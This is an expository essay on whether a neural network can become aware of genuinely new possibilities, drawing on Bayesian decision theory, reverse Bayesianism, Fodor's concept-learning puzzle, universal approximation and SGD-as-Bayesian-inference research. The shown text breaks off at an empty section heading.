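# Can a Neural Network Become Aware of New Possibilities?

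## What awareness growth is and why a neural network is a hard case

Awareness growth happens when an agent comes to entertain a possibility it had never conceived of. Decision theorists distinguish it from ordinary learning, in which an agent becomes more or less confident in possibilities it had already conceived of. Economists and computer scientists have studied awareness growth since the late 1980s, and more philosophers have taken it up over roughly the past decade. Almost all of this work concerns agents whose possibilities a theorist can list. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, contains no such list. So when training enables a network to do something new, it is hard to tell whether the network has gained a possibility or has only come to favour one it had from the start.

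### Uncertainty, probability zero and unawareness

Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, gives the example of a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy a flat. She has heard that her rent might rise. Suppose she gives this a probability of 0.6, so she is uncertain about it. Suppose she has also considered whether her landlord might waive the rent altogether, and has dismissed the idea, giving it a probability of zero. But it has not occurred to her that the owner could sell her current flat and leave her with nothing to rent. She is unaware of this possibility. Unawareness means not conceiving of a possibility at all, as opposed to thinking it unlikely or false, so she has no probability for a sale, not even zero.

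Being unaware of an event differs from giving it probability zero. A tenant who gives probability zero to the landlord waiving the rent must give probability one to the landlord continuing to charge it. But an agent unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation, as the economist Li (2008) pointed out in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, and no probability function can give zero to both. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, turned this into a behavioural criterion. An event is "null" for an agent when the prizes that depend on it make no difference to the agent's choices, and an agent is unaware of an event when the event and its negation are both null.

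The difference is hard to observe in practice. Asking the tenant whether she would bet on a sale makes her aware that a sale is possible. Ordinary behaviour may not reveal the difference either. In Li's example, Alex faces an urn of red, black and white balls but is unaware of the red ones. Alex would bet on "black or white" just as readily as someone who had considered red and ruled it out.

Authors also disagree about what counts as not conceiving of something. For Steele and Stefánsson, an agent is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her current decision without further evidence or reflection. By that test the tenant is unaware of the sale, although she knows what selling a flat is. Tada (2026), in *Partially Endogenous State Space Expansion Model of Growing Awareness*, follows Schipper in treating unawareness as a lack of concepts, which is more than a lack of information.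 Before Robert Koch identified the cholera bacillus in 1883, nobody could describe a state of the world in which that bacillus had got into a well. Yet, as Tada notes, the physician John Snow had traced cholera to contaminated well water in the 1850s. Snow's conclusions tracked the bacillus fairly closely although he had no concept of it, and much of the disagreement about networks concerns similar cases.

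### Why conditionalization cannot add a possibility

Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, represents an agent's degrees of belief, or credences, as probabilities that sum to 1 over the possibilities the agent recognises. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, regards the theory as essentially correct for agents who can judge probabilities precisely and are aware of every option and every relevant possibility. Real agents often fall short of that, and the theory's rule for learning, conditionalization, then has nothing to offer them. On learning some evidence E, the rule sets the new credence in any proposition X as follows:

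P_new(X) = P(X and E) / P(E)

Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* gives an example about the politics of a friend called Jan. You think Jan is a liberal (credence 3/12), a centrist (2/12) or a conservative (7/12), and then you learn that Jan is not a conservative. To update, you divide your credences in the other two options by 5/12, your old credence in the evidence, so "liberal" rises to 3/5, "centrist" rises to 2/5 and "conservative" drops to 0. Now suppose you instead acquire the concept of a leftist, which you take to exclude all three labels, without learning any new fact about Jan. To give you a new credence in "Jan is a leftist", the formula needs an old one, but you never had one.

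Setting the missing probability to zero does not help, because conditionalization only moves probability among possibilities that already have some. Let X and Y be everything an agent has considered, so that P(X or Y) = 1, and let Z be a new possibility incompatible with both. Credences in incompatible propositions add, and their total cannot exceed 1, so P(Z) must be 0. "Z and E" cannot be more probable than Z, so P(Z and E) / P(E) is also 0 for any evidence E with nonzero probability. Conditionalizing on Z itself is impossible, because the formula would divide by P(Z), which is 0.

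One repair is to put an entry for "something else" on the list from the beginning. If the tenant had kept back a credence of 0.1 for other things her landlord might do, she would only have to divide that 0.1 when she thought of a sale. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general model. They argue that the tenant could make sense of "something else" only if she had some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, including those she cannot articulate. They add that many agents never suspect that anything is missing. But they allow that a better-informed modeller may find the extra entry useful when describing the agent from outside.

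Philosophers still disagree about how serious a problem awareness growth is for orthodox Bayesianism. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, holds that the orthodox theory cannot account for a completely new possibility, because it treats all learning as updating prior beliefs. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that awareness growth gives no good reason to abandon the theory.

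### Refinement, expansion and reverse Bayesianism

An agent's awareness state is the set of propositions it can currently entertain. Bradley illustrates two ways it can grow with an example about tomorrow's weather, which Mahtani (2021) sets out in full in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*. You think the day may be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either cold or hot, which makes eight combinations. Then you realise that the air may be humid or not, which splits each combination in two and gives you sixteen. This is refinement, which splits an old possibility into finer ones. Suppose instead that mist occurs to you, and that mist rules out cloud, rain, snow and sun. You gain "cold and misty" and "hot and misty", which makes ten combinations. This is expansion, which adds a possibility incompatible with all those previously considered. Steele and Stefánsson offer a way to tell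 the two apart by the length of the descriptions. Refinement makes at least some descriptions longer ("cold and rainy" becomes "cold, rainy and humid"), while expansion adds descriptions of the old length.

The same discovery can split an old category or add a new one, depending on how the agent sorted things beforehand. Li considers a version of the urn case in which Alex missed the red balls because he could not tell red from black. His old category "black" covered balls of both colours, and learning about red splits it. For someone who could see the difference but had never thought of a third colour, red would be an addition. An observer who does not know what the old categories covered cannot tell which kind of growth took place.

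In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) construct an agent's possibilities from its available acts and their possible consequences. A state of the world assigns one consequence to every act, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, the number rises to 3² = 9, and five of these states are wholly new. In their example, Columbus could allow for shipwreck, turning back and reaching India, but he could not have listed discovering a new continent. If the agent instead discovers a third act, the number rises from four to 2³ = 8. Each old state splits in two because it must now also specify the new act's consequence.

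Karni and Vierø then propose a rule for credences. As the space of states expands, probability should flow to the new states from the old ones in proportion to what each old one had. Reverse Bayesianism is this rule that awareness growth should leave unchanged the ratios between credences in the old possibilities. With P for the credences before and P' for those after, and with A and B both possibilities that the agent already had in view and gave some credence:

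P'(A) / P'(B) = P(A) / P(B)

In Mahtani's weather example, your credence is 0.4 in "cold and rainy" and 0.1 in "cold and snowy", a ratio of four to one. Suppose you now think of mist and give it 0.2. Your credences in the old possibilities must then add up to 0.8 instead of 1, so each shrinks by a fifth.

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cold and rainy | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Cold and snowy | 0.10 | 0.08 |
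| The six other old combinations, together | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Misty, cold or hot | none | 0.20 |

The credences in rain and snow are still in a ratio of four to one. The rule's name makes sense because conditionalizing the new credences on there being no mist reverses the change. For rain, 0.32 / 0.8 returns the original 0.40. The share for mist was a free choice, since the rule governs only the old possibilities. In a refinement, the old credences need not shrink. If you gave 0.2 to "cold and cloudy", it keeps 0.2, and you choose how to divide that between humid and dry.

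Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, apply the rule only to incompatible "basic" propositions, which contain no "not", "and" or "or". Without that limit, it would also cover pairs such as "rainy" and "not rainy". Credences in those two always sum to 1, so if their ratio were fixed, neither could change, and the credence in "rainy" could not shrink to make room for mist.

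Reverse Bayesianism has several defenders, but Mahtani and others have offered counterexamples. Pettigrew applied six arguments for conditionalization to awareness growth and found that they supported three different norms. One permits any new credences, and another is implausibly strict. The rule describes people better than these objections might suggest. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025) reports experiments in which participants did not systematically depart from the rule when a surprise left parts of the old world in place, though they eventually revised their whole picture of the world when a change of regime was possible.

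Karni and Vierø's theory also leaves open what produces the new possibility. Tada objects that growth comes from outside the model, and the theory applies only once it has happened. This may be tolerable for a person, who can report that something has just occurred to her, but with a neural network one has to look at the mechanism.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. A small one for forecasting the weather might take in three numbers (air pressure, temperature and moisture) and pass them to a middle layer of five units. Each unit has its own constant, called a weight, for each input. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and one more constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Four output units combine those five numbers in a similar way. A last step, the softmax, turns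 the four totals into positive numbers that sum to 1. One can read these as the probabilities of cloudy, rainy, snowy and sunny weather.

A network's architecture is how many units it has, how they connect and what operations they perform. Engineers normally choose it before training begins. The architecture here has 20 constants in the middle layer and 24 in the output layer, for a total of 44. For simplicity, we can call them all weights. Large language models have billions or more. The architecture and the weights together determine which function the network computes.

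Training starts from random weights. A program feeds in one day's readings, compares the output with the weather that followed, and scores the error with a quantity called the loss. If it rained and the network had put 0.25 on rain, a common choice of loss is −ln 0.25, about 1.39. Had the network put 0.8 on rain, the loss would have been about 0.22. Calculus yields, for each weight, the slope of the loss: how fast the error would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step downhill,

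new weight = old weight − step size × slope

and the program repeats this over many days of data. At no point does the procedure enter a new proposition on a list. It changes 44 numbers.

Activations are the numbers that the middle units produce for a particular input. The weights usually stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input. A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode. For example, the five activations define a point in a five-dimensional activation space, and that point may shift in a particular direction whenever a storm front is approaching. That direction then encodes an approaching front, even though none of the three inputs is labelled "front" and no engineer designed the network to represent one.

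A network's outputs are a poor guide to its awareness state. The forecaster has four outputs, their values sum to 1, and mist gets no share, which looks like the Bayesian's predicament. But engineers chose those four labels, and the labels don't show whether the network represents fronts. A language model has the opposite problem. It outputs probabilities for the next word or word fragment, and a sequence of fragments can spell out any sentence. Softmax never yields an exact zero, so in principle every sentence gets some probability, however small. But giving a probability to a string of words is different from having a credence in what the words mean. A model whose training text stopped in 1850 would still give a minute probability to "a bacillus causes cholera", yet few people would conclude that the model had conceived of the bacillus.

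### Hypothesis spaces, listed and implied

A hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses from which a learner can choose. Sometimes it is an actual list. For example, a program that estimates how often a coin lands heads might store three hypotheses, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with a credence of one third in each. After one toss that lands heads, conditionalization changes the credences to 0.20, 0.33 and 0.47. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, a long run of tosses will bring the program's credence in 0.7, the nearest value it has, close to 1. The program can't assign any credence to 0.9 unless a programmer adds it to the list, and anyone inspecting the program's memory could then see that the hypothesis space had expanded.

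The forecasting network stores no such entries. Each setting of its 44 weights gives a function from readings to forecasts, and its hypothesis space is the set of all these functions, which the architecture determines. The learning rule also matters, because gradient descent from a given starting point reaches some settings easily and others almost never. The network has only one setting of its weights at a time, whereas the coin program weighs three hypotheses against each other.

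Two terms distinguish these cases. The latent hypothesis space is everything a learner could represent, given its architecture and learning rule. The explicit hypothesis space contains the hypotheses it can currently evaluate, compare and use. For the coin program, the two spaces are the same. A neural network's latent space is enormous, and training does not enlarge it as long as the architecture and learning rule stay fixed. It is much less clear what belongs in the network's explicit space. Candidates include the single function its current weights compute, the features its later layers use, and whatever a suitable prompt can bring out.

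Steele and Stefánsson wrote about reasoning agents, not networks, but one can try extending their test for awareness to the forecaster. Before training, an approaching front does not reliably influence the output, although some setting of the 44 weights would make it do so. After training, it does. By the extended test, the network has become aware of something. Judged by its latent hypothesis space, however, it has gained nothing, because that space already included the function it now computes. The puzzle is which of these standards, if either, correctly identifies awareness growth.

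The answer matters for an updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen before receiving its observations. Such an agent may have settled on its policy while unaware of something important. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* explores how the agent might revisit early commitments when its awareness grows. Applying the idea to a trained network would require a way to distinguish awareness growth from ordinary learning.

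Few authors have asked about networks in these terms, but three views are possible. The first is that the architecture and learning rule fix a network's possibilities in advance, and training only selects among them. The second is that a network's awareness grows when it forms a concept that its later processing, or a stated method of elicitation, can use. The third and most sceptical is that only an agent that can entertain propositions can be aware or unaware of them, so the notion does not apply to networks.

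## The view that a network's hypothesis space is fixed from the start

On the fixed-space view, everything a network will ever compute was available before training began, so training never gives it a new possibility. The strongest argument for this view starts from an old puzzle about how people learn concepts.

### Fodor's puzzle about learning concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from 1975 onwards that learning cannot supply a genuinely new concept. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, sets out a late version of the argument. Fodor assumed that learning a concept means testing hypotheses against experience. To learn the concept "magnetic", a child must consider some hypothesis about magnetic things, for example that they stick to the fridge. To consider it, she must be able to think of things as magnetic, which requires already having the concept. So she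 cannot have acquired the concept by testing the hypothesis.

*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) illustrates the kind of learning Fodor had in mind with an experiment in which people learn from examples that the made-up word "dax" means "small or red". Participants combine concepts they already have, such as "small", "red" and "circle", and shift their belief from one combination to another as they see more examples. For Fodor, this only settles which combination "dax" stands for. Conditionalization, likewise, only shifts belief among hypotheses the learner already has.

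In 1981 Fodor held that most concepts expressed by a single word, such as "carburettor", are not built from simpler concepts and must be innate, although experience may trigger them. By 2008 he had extended the argument to compound concepts such as "green or triangular", but he also allowed that people might acquire concepts through a brute neurological process, which he did not count as learning.

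In explaining Fodor's argument, Rule and Piantadosi apply it to neural networks. On this account, each weight setting expresses a hypothesis, and training only selects among settings that were available from the start. But the argument fits neural networks only loosely, because gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single setting of the weights rather than listing hypotheses and testing them. A network might therefore escape Fodor's circle because it never tests a hypothesis in his sense. The fixed-space view needs an argument that doesn't depend on how the learner searches.

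### Perfors's regress argument

In *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, the psychologist Perfors (2012) answers the complaint that Bayesian models of human learning seem to discover nothing, because the modeller specifies every hypothesis at the outset. She begins by distinguishing latent from explicit hypothesis spaces, using a typewriter as an example. An English typewriter with unlimited paper can produce *The Tempest*, but it cannot produce a Vermeer or a poem in Russian. All the documents it could type make up the latent space, and those typed so far make up the explicit space. The difference matters because nobody can read, edit or burn a document that exists only in the latent space, and a learner likewise cannot work with a hypothesis that exists only there.

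Learning, for Perfors, consists of generating hypotheses, which moves them from the latent space to the explicit one, and then testing them. Neither step enlarges the latent space. She then argues that nothing else could enlarge it either:

1. Suppose a learner adds a hypothesis to its latent space. Either something explains the addition or nothing does.
2. An explanation would have to cite some rule or process by which the learner adds hypotheses.
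3. That rule has a definite range of possible results. This range is a larger latent space, which existed before the learner added anything.
4. If nothing explains the addition, the hypothesis turned up arbitrarily. Perfors thinks that this is not what most people mean by learning, and that nobody could study it scientifically.

The argument extends to networks that grow. Some training programs add hidden units when the error stops falling, so the weather forecaster with five hidden units might end up with nine, and could then compute functions that no five-unit version can. By Perfors's reasoning, the learner's latent space already included every network the program could build. The argument applies less clearly when an engineer decides to add a fifth output for mist, because no rule in the program led to that decision. Counting the engineer as part of the learner would save the argument,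 but then the contents of the latent space would depend on what one counts as part of the learner.

Perfors applies the distinction to neural networks. She points out that a network's architecture, functional form and learning rules implicitly define a hypothesis space, although people often suppose that networks start with very little built in. She adds that one can view a network as doing Bayesian inference over a very large set of continuous functions.

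Yet she thinks that people do learn concepts, even though the fixed-space view takes its best premise from her. She calls Fodor's point "true but trivial". All concepts are innate if a concept is anything the brain can represent, but most need not be if having a concept means being able to reason with it. To show how people might acquire concepts, she describes a learner who fits bell curves to data and finds new curves to try by adjusting a mean and a variance, which are not themselves curves. In the same way, the brain may build "carburettor" out of parts that are not concepts, so the learner need not have the concept, or a definition of it, beforehand.

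### A network that can never compute XOR and one that always could

A very small network can illustrate a hypothesis space that stays the same throughout training. A Boolean function of two inputs takes two values, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. There are four possible input pairs and two outputs for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. One of them, XOR ("exclusive or"), returns 1 when exactly one input is 1.

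A threshold unit works like the forecaster's middle units, except that it outputs 1 if its total, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, is above zero and 0 otherwise. With suitable values for the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b, it can compute 14 of the 16 functions. Two of these ignore the inputs, and four copy or reverse one input. The other eight, which *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) lists, are ANDs and ORs of the inputs or their negations. To compute XOR, the unit would have to meet four conditions:

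- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. The two cannot both be true, so no setting works. The same reasoning rules out the negation of XOR, which returns 1 when the inputs match.

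Now suppose two hidden threshold units each receive both inputs and pass their results to a third, the output unit. This network has nine adjustable numbers. Let one hidden unit compute OR, using the total x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and the other compute NAND ("not both"), using 1.5 − x₁ − x₂. The output unit adds their results and subtracts 1.5, so it gives 1 only when both hidden units do.

| Inputs | OR unit | NAND unit | Output |
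|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output column is XOR. Reversing the signs in the output unit gives the negation of XOR. For any of the other 14 functions, one hidden unit can compute the function and the output unit can copy the result, so this network can compute all 16.

Suppose the output unit had instead started with a weight of 1 on the OR unit, a weight of 0 on the NAND unit and a constant of −0.5, so that the network computed OR. Changing the 0 to 1 and the −0.5 to −1.5 makes it compute XOR. On the fixed-space view, the network has gained no possibility, because its nine numbers allowed both settings all along. XOR was latent in this network before any training, whereas no training could make the single unit compute it. So the view captures a real difference between the two networks, but no difference between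 the same network before and after training.

XOR is a function, a rule for turning inputs into outputs, whereas an awareness state is a set of propositions. The arithmetic alone therefore does not show that the larger network always had the possibility that exactly one input is on. That conclusion also requires a premise linking the functions a network could compute to the propositions it can entertain.

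### What universal approximation theorems show

Practical networks have far larger latent spaces, and the best-known result about their size is the universal approximation theorem. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, presents the version due to the mathematician George Cybenko. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance ε, however small. Then there is a network φ with a single hidden layer such that, for every input x in that range,

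|f(x) − φ(x)| < ε

Cybenko's theorem concerns units whose output rises in an S-shaped curve. With a very large weight, the curve becomes almost a step. If two steps start at slightly different points, subtracting one from the other leaves a bump. With enough bumps of the right heights, a network can trace any continuous curve.

Not every network contains every possibility from the start. The number of hidden units needed to approximate a function depends on the function and on how much error is acceptable, so *Learning Without Training* (2026) defines universal approximation as a property of a sequence of hypothesis spaces. A forecaster with five hidden units is a single network, and there are many functions it cannot approximate well. Adding units would not help it distinguish two days with the same pressure, temperature and moisture, because it can compute only functions of its inputs.

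The theorem also does not show that training will find the right weights. Halverson stresses that good weights can exist without gradient descent ever reaching them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates approximation from optimization (the search for good weights) and generalization (success on new data). If the latent space includes only what the learning rule can reach, as the phrase "given its architecture and learning rule" suggests, it may be much smaller than the set of functions the architecture can express.

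A language model's hypothesis space also depends on how much computation one counts. Halverson describes a similar approximation theorem for transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. But a transformer of fixed depth performs a fixed number of sequential steps each time it processes its input, so it cannot solve some inherently sequential problems. If it can write intermediate text and read it back, it gets more steps and can solve more of them. The set of functions it can compute in a single pass therefore differs from the set it can compute with a long chain of reasoning, although training changes neither. Anyone who claims that a language model's possibilities never change must say which set they mean.

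### Training as Bayesian inference over weights

Perfors suggests that it is more useful to ask how large a learner's latent space is, and how strongly its prior favours some hypotheses, than whether it has one. Researchers have worked out what a network's prior might be, and their work gives the fixed-space view its most exact form. Training begins with random weights, so every function f that the network can express has some probability P(f) of being the one those weights compute. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, treat this as the prior. On a set S of training examples, Bayes' rule then gives

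P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S)

where P(S | f) is 1 if f gets every example right and 0 otherwise. In effect, the data strike out every function that makes a mistake, and the surviving functions keep their old ratios.

When the larger network above is trained on three rows of the XOR table, leaving out the row for 1 and 1, only OR and XOR fit the data. If, for illustration, random weights produce OR ten times as often as XOR, the posterior is 10/11 for OR and 1/11 for XOR, and the fourth row raises the probability of XOR to 1. For the single unit, XOR has a prior of 0, so the probability of OR reaches 1 after three rows, and the fourth row rules out every function the unit can compute. If training works this way, a network that learns XOR is updating as an ordinary Bayesian does, and there is no awareness growth to explain.

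Mingard, Valle-Pérez and their co-authors tested how well this picture fits stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each slope from a small random batch of examples. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment from different random starts, on data such as handwritten digits and film reviews. They stopped each run once the network made no errors on the training examples, then counted how often each pattern of answers to the test examples occurred. These frequencies correlated closely with estimates of the Bayesian posterior, with smaller differences that depended on choices such as the training algorithm and batch size.

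Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied Boolean functions of seven inputs. The table of such a function has 2⁷ = 128 rows, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers trained networks on 64 rows and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 rows, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the other rows. The networks did much better when the target function was simple, because random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. Drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakened this bias, and the networks did worse on the simpler targets, even though the architecture could still express the same functions. So knowing that a function belongs to the latent space is very little help in predicting whether a network will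 learn it.

The Bayesian picture has several limits. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, notes that genuine Bayesian inference is not computationally feasible, so engineers use SGD, a local search. There is little reason to expect in advance that a local search will favour the same solutions, although there is growing evidence that it does. Larsson's mathematical model suggests why, but it assumes a simple kind of noise and a very smooth loss, which excludes networks built from units like the forecaster's, whose output has a kink at zero. Training can also get stuck at a poor setting of the weights. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that this cannot happen in the Bayesian setting as long as there is some noise, and it discards the runs that got stuck before comparing training with its theory. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as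 Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that the tuning of SGD with a constant step size affects how closely it approximates the posterior.

Even if the match were perfect, the probabilities would belong to the theorist, much like the "something else" entry that Steele and Stefánsson allow an outside modeller. The posterior describes how often different functions turn up across many training runs, and nothing in a single network need correspond to a credence of 1/11 in XOR. The theorist can use the prior over functions to work out what training may produce, but this doesn't show that the untrained network was aware of XOR as a possibility.

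### Whether the view makes unawareness impossible

The brain's structure also limits what it can represent, and Perfors says explicitly that the brain must come with a latent hypothesis space. The tenant's brain could represent the sale of her flat before the idea occurred to her, and John Snow's brain could presumably have represented the cholera bacillus. If having a possibility in one's latent space were enough for awareness, the tenant would already have been aware of the sale, and Snow of the bacillus. People could be unaware only of what no human brain can represent, and since they could never become aware of that, awareness growth would be impossible.

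One could accept this result, but doing so would erase the difference between the tenant who has dismissed a possibility and the tenant who has never thought of it. The psychologist Susan Carey, whom Rule and Piantadosi quote, calls this way of talking about having a concept "unproblematic, but empty", because even the firmest opponent of innate concepts would agree that people can develop the concepts they do develop. One could instead apply the latent standard to networks and a stricter one to people, but that would require a relevant difference between them. Having a fixed latent space is not such a difference, since brains have one too. Some networks have features that barely change during training, and a defender might point to these, but not all networks are like that. A fixed space of possibilities also does not by itself rule out awareness growth, since de Canson accepts both.

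Rule and Piantadosi go further than Perfors in answering Fodor. They argue that human minds are Turing-universal, meaning that a mind with unlimited time and memory could carry out any possible computation. Part of their evidence is that people learn to use and reason about provably universal systems, such as programming languages. If concepts are computations, such a mind can express every concept, so it makes no sense to require that learning extend its expressive power.

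However, real minds have limited memory, and Rule and Piantadosi think the hypothesis space of such a mind can grow. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at once cannot express a concept that needs six. If it groups the six symbols into two chunks of three and names each chunk, it can express the concept with two symbols. This enlarges what the mind can express within its limits, but it does not defeat Perfors's regress, because the procedure for grouping and naming has its own range of possible results, which was there from the start.

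Their reply to the circle itself is that concepts have parts that are not concepts, much as a text file consists of bits and not of smaller text files. A learner can assemble and test such parts without already having the concept they will form. They also reject the assumption that one either has a concept or lacks it. Let T(c) be the total information needed to specify a concept c, and R(c) the information that a learner must still extract from its environment to represent it. Then

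degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary keyboard, the typist must supply nearly all of it, so the program possesses almost none of the book. A second word processor has 19 additional unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts one chapter. Its user only has to press them in the right order, which takes log₂(19!), or about 57 bits, so the program possesses the remaining 586,943. Both programs can produce the same texts, so their latent spaces are identical.

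One can extend this measure to networks, although Rule and Piantadosi do not work out such a case. Singling out a function with prior probability P(f) takes −log₂ P(f) bits. The seven-input functions have an average probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, which corresponds to 128 bits, as many as it takes to write out the whole table. Even for the networks with the weakened bias, Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than average, so singling one out takes about 45 bits. Once a network has learned such a function, it needs no further data to compute it, so the missing information has fallen from about 45 bits to zero while the latent space has stayed the same.

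This measure detects a change when a network learns, but it does not separate awareness growth from ordinary learning. Rule and Piantadosi accept that any increase in confidence in a hypothesis makes that hypothesis easier to select, and so counts as partly acquiring the concept. By that standard, the tenant partly acquires the concept of a rent rise whenever she becomes more confident that her rent will rise.

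Deigan keeps the all-or-nothing notion but attacks a different step in Fodor's circle, the assumption that anyone who considers a hypothesis was already able to consider it. People sometimes do by luck what they have no ability to do. If Cindy draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 and gets number 58, it does not follow that she had the ability to draw number 58. Many cognitive scientists think that human minds generate hypotheses partly at random. A child who divides the world into magnets and everything else might hit by chance on a theory with a third category, things that magnets attract but that do not attract each other. If this theory predicts her observations better, she keeps it and can return to it whenever she likes. Deigan argues that only then does she have the concept "magnetic", and that she has learned it by testing a hypothesis.

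Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who designed the learning model behind this example, conceded to Fodor that, in a sense, learning only redistributes probability over an existing hypothesis space. Deigan thinks they conceded too much. Just as a procedure can generate any legal sequence of chess moves without containing a representation of each sequence, a learner can generate any theory in a space without already being able to think each one.

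The point about chess also applies to networks. The larger network's nine numbers can be set to compute XOR, but before training nothing in the network need represent XOR. The point about luck applies less well. Rule and Piantadosi object that it does not help with deterministic learners, and gradient descent is deterministic once the starting weights and the order of the examples are fixed. Chance enters only through those two choices. If a network reaches the same function from almost any starting point, as may happen with a very simple target, its success is not luck, and Deigan's argument gives no reason to deny that it had the ability all along.

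## The view that forming a usable concept is awareness growth

A network's latent hypothesis space can stay the same throughout training while the distinctions the network can use change. On the concept-forming view, a network's awareness grows when it first becomes able to use a concept. The best philosophical support for this view comes from Chloé de Canson's account of how awareness grows in people, though she does not apply it to networks.

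### Awareness growth as finer discernment

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson imagines someone who has received a wrapped book and wonders about its genre. The recipient thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. Realising that books come as paperbacks or hardbacks would split both possibilities, and learning that some poems are in prose would split only the second. Philosophers agree that both discoveries are refinements. Many would call the discovery of short stories an expansion, because a book of short stories is neither a novel nor a collection of poems, but de Canson argues that this too is a refinement.

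Her argument rests on two commitments of orthodox Bayesianism. First, an agent who entertains some propositions also entertains every proposition that "not", "and" and "or" can build from them. Second, the space of possibilities covers everything that is possible, whether or not the agent has thought of it. The recipient entertains "novel or poems", and so must also entertain "neither a novel nor poems". This is a catch-all proposition, like the tenant's entry for "something else". Other philosophers had treated catch-alls as a way to make room for later awareness growth, but de Canson points out that the orthodox theory requires them even for an agent whose awareness never grows.

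When the recipient thinks of short stories, the catch-all "something else" splits in two. Suppose the recipient's credences were 0.5 in a novel, 0.2 in poems and 0.3 in something else. Afterwards, the first two might stay the same, while the 0.3 is divided into 0.1 in short stories and 0.2 in something else still. Every old proposition remains, and "something else" now means "short stories or something else still". For de Canson, awareness growth is therefore an increase in the power of discernment. The recipient used to lump together all books that were neither novels nor poems, and can now tell some of them apart.

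### Whether anyone can have a credence in "something else"

Many philosophers think catch-alls are defective. They argue that nobody can spell out a catch-all's content, so nobody can work out how it relates to the evidence, and any credence in it would be arbitrary. For example, physicists in the 1890s could hardly judge how well an unformulated theory fitted the data, although they could compare the fit of two classical theories.

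De Canson replies that a person can know a good deal about a proposition without being able to state it. Someone who is given a book by a lover of experimental literature has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to think that no one has formulated the correct one yet.

She also doubts that anyone can say what makes catch-alls less intelligible than ordinary propositions. The recipient cannot list every book that is neither a novel nor a book of poems, but cannot list every novel either. Someone with no training in physics can have credences in supersymmetry and quantum gravity without understanding either. Ordinary propositions can be just as hard to assess, since the recipient may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than a book of poems. If Bayesians excluded every proposition that is hard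 to assess, they would lose much of what they want to model.

These replies show that a person can have a reasonable credence in "something else". They leave open how much of that credence should go to the new possibility, as is the case in any refinement.

### The rival view that the space itself changes

Steele and Stefánsson instead build an agent's possibilities from the basic propositions she is aware of. Suppose you are wondering about tonight's film at the local cinema, and your basic propositions are "French", "German", "thriller" and "comedy". Each possibility is a combination of truth values for these propositions, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Four remain after you remove the inconsistent ones, such as those where the film is both French and German. If it then occurs to you that the film could be a drama, you have five basic propositions and six consistent combinations. Strictly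 speaking, all six are new, because none of the old combinations included a truth value for "drama". On this model, awareness growth replaces the old space of possibilities with a new one.

De Canson, in *On Algebra Relativisation* (2024), objects that this view requires people to be absurdly confident. Before you think of dramas, "thriller or comedy" is true in every possibility you have, so your credence in it must be 1, and you should be willing to bet your life on it. But someone who can't name a third genre may still leave open that there is one. In de Canson's view, decisions should depend on what an agent takes to be possible, which can include much that the agent can't articulate.

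Steele and Stefánsson accept that an agent can have a credence in an unspecified alternative, but they deny that rationality obviously requires every agent to have one, and they want a model that leaves the question open. The hardest case De Canson considers is an agent who is convinced that every book must be a novel or a collection of poems, and who therefore has no catch-all to split. She regards this as an instance of the older problem that orthodox Bayesianism expects agents to recognise every necessary truth. This may be fair, but her account still leaves out at least one kind of awareness growth.

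### From discernment to groups of inputs

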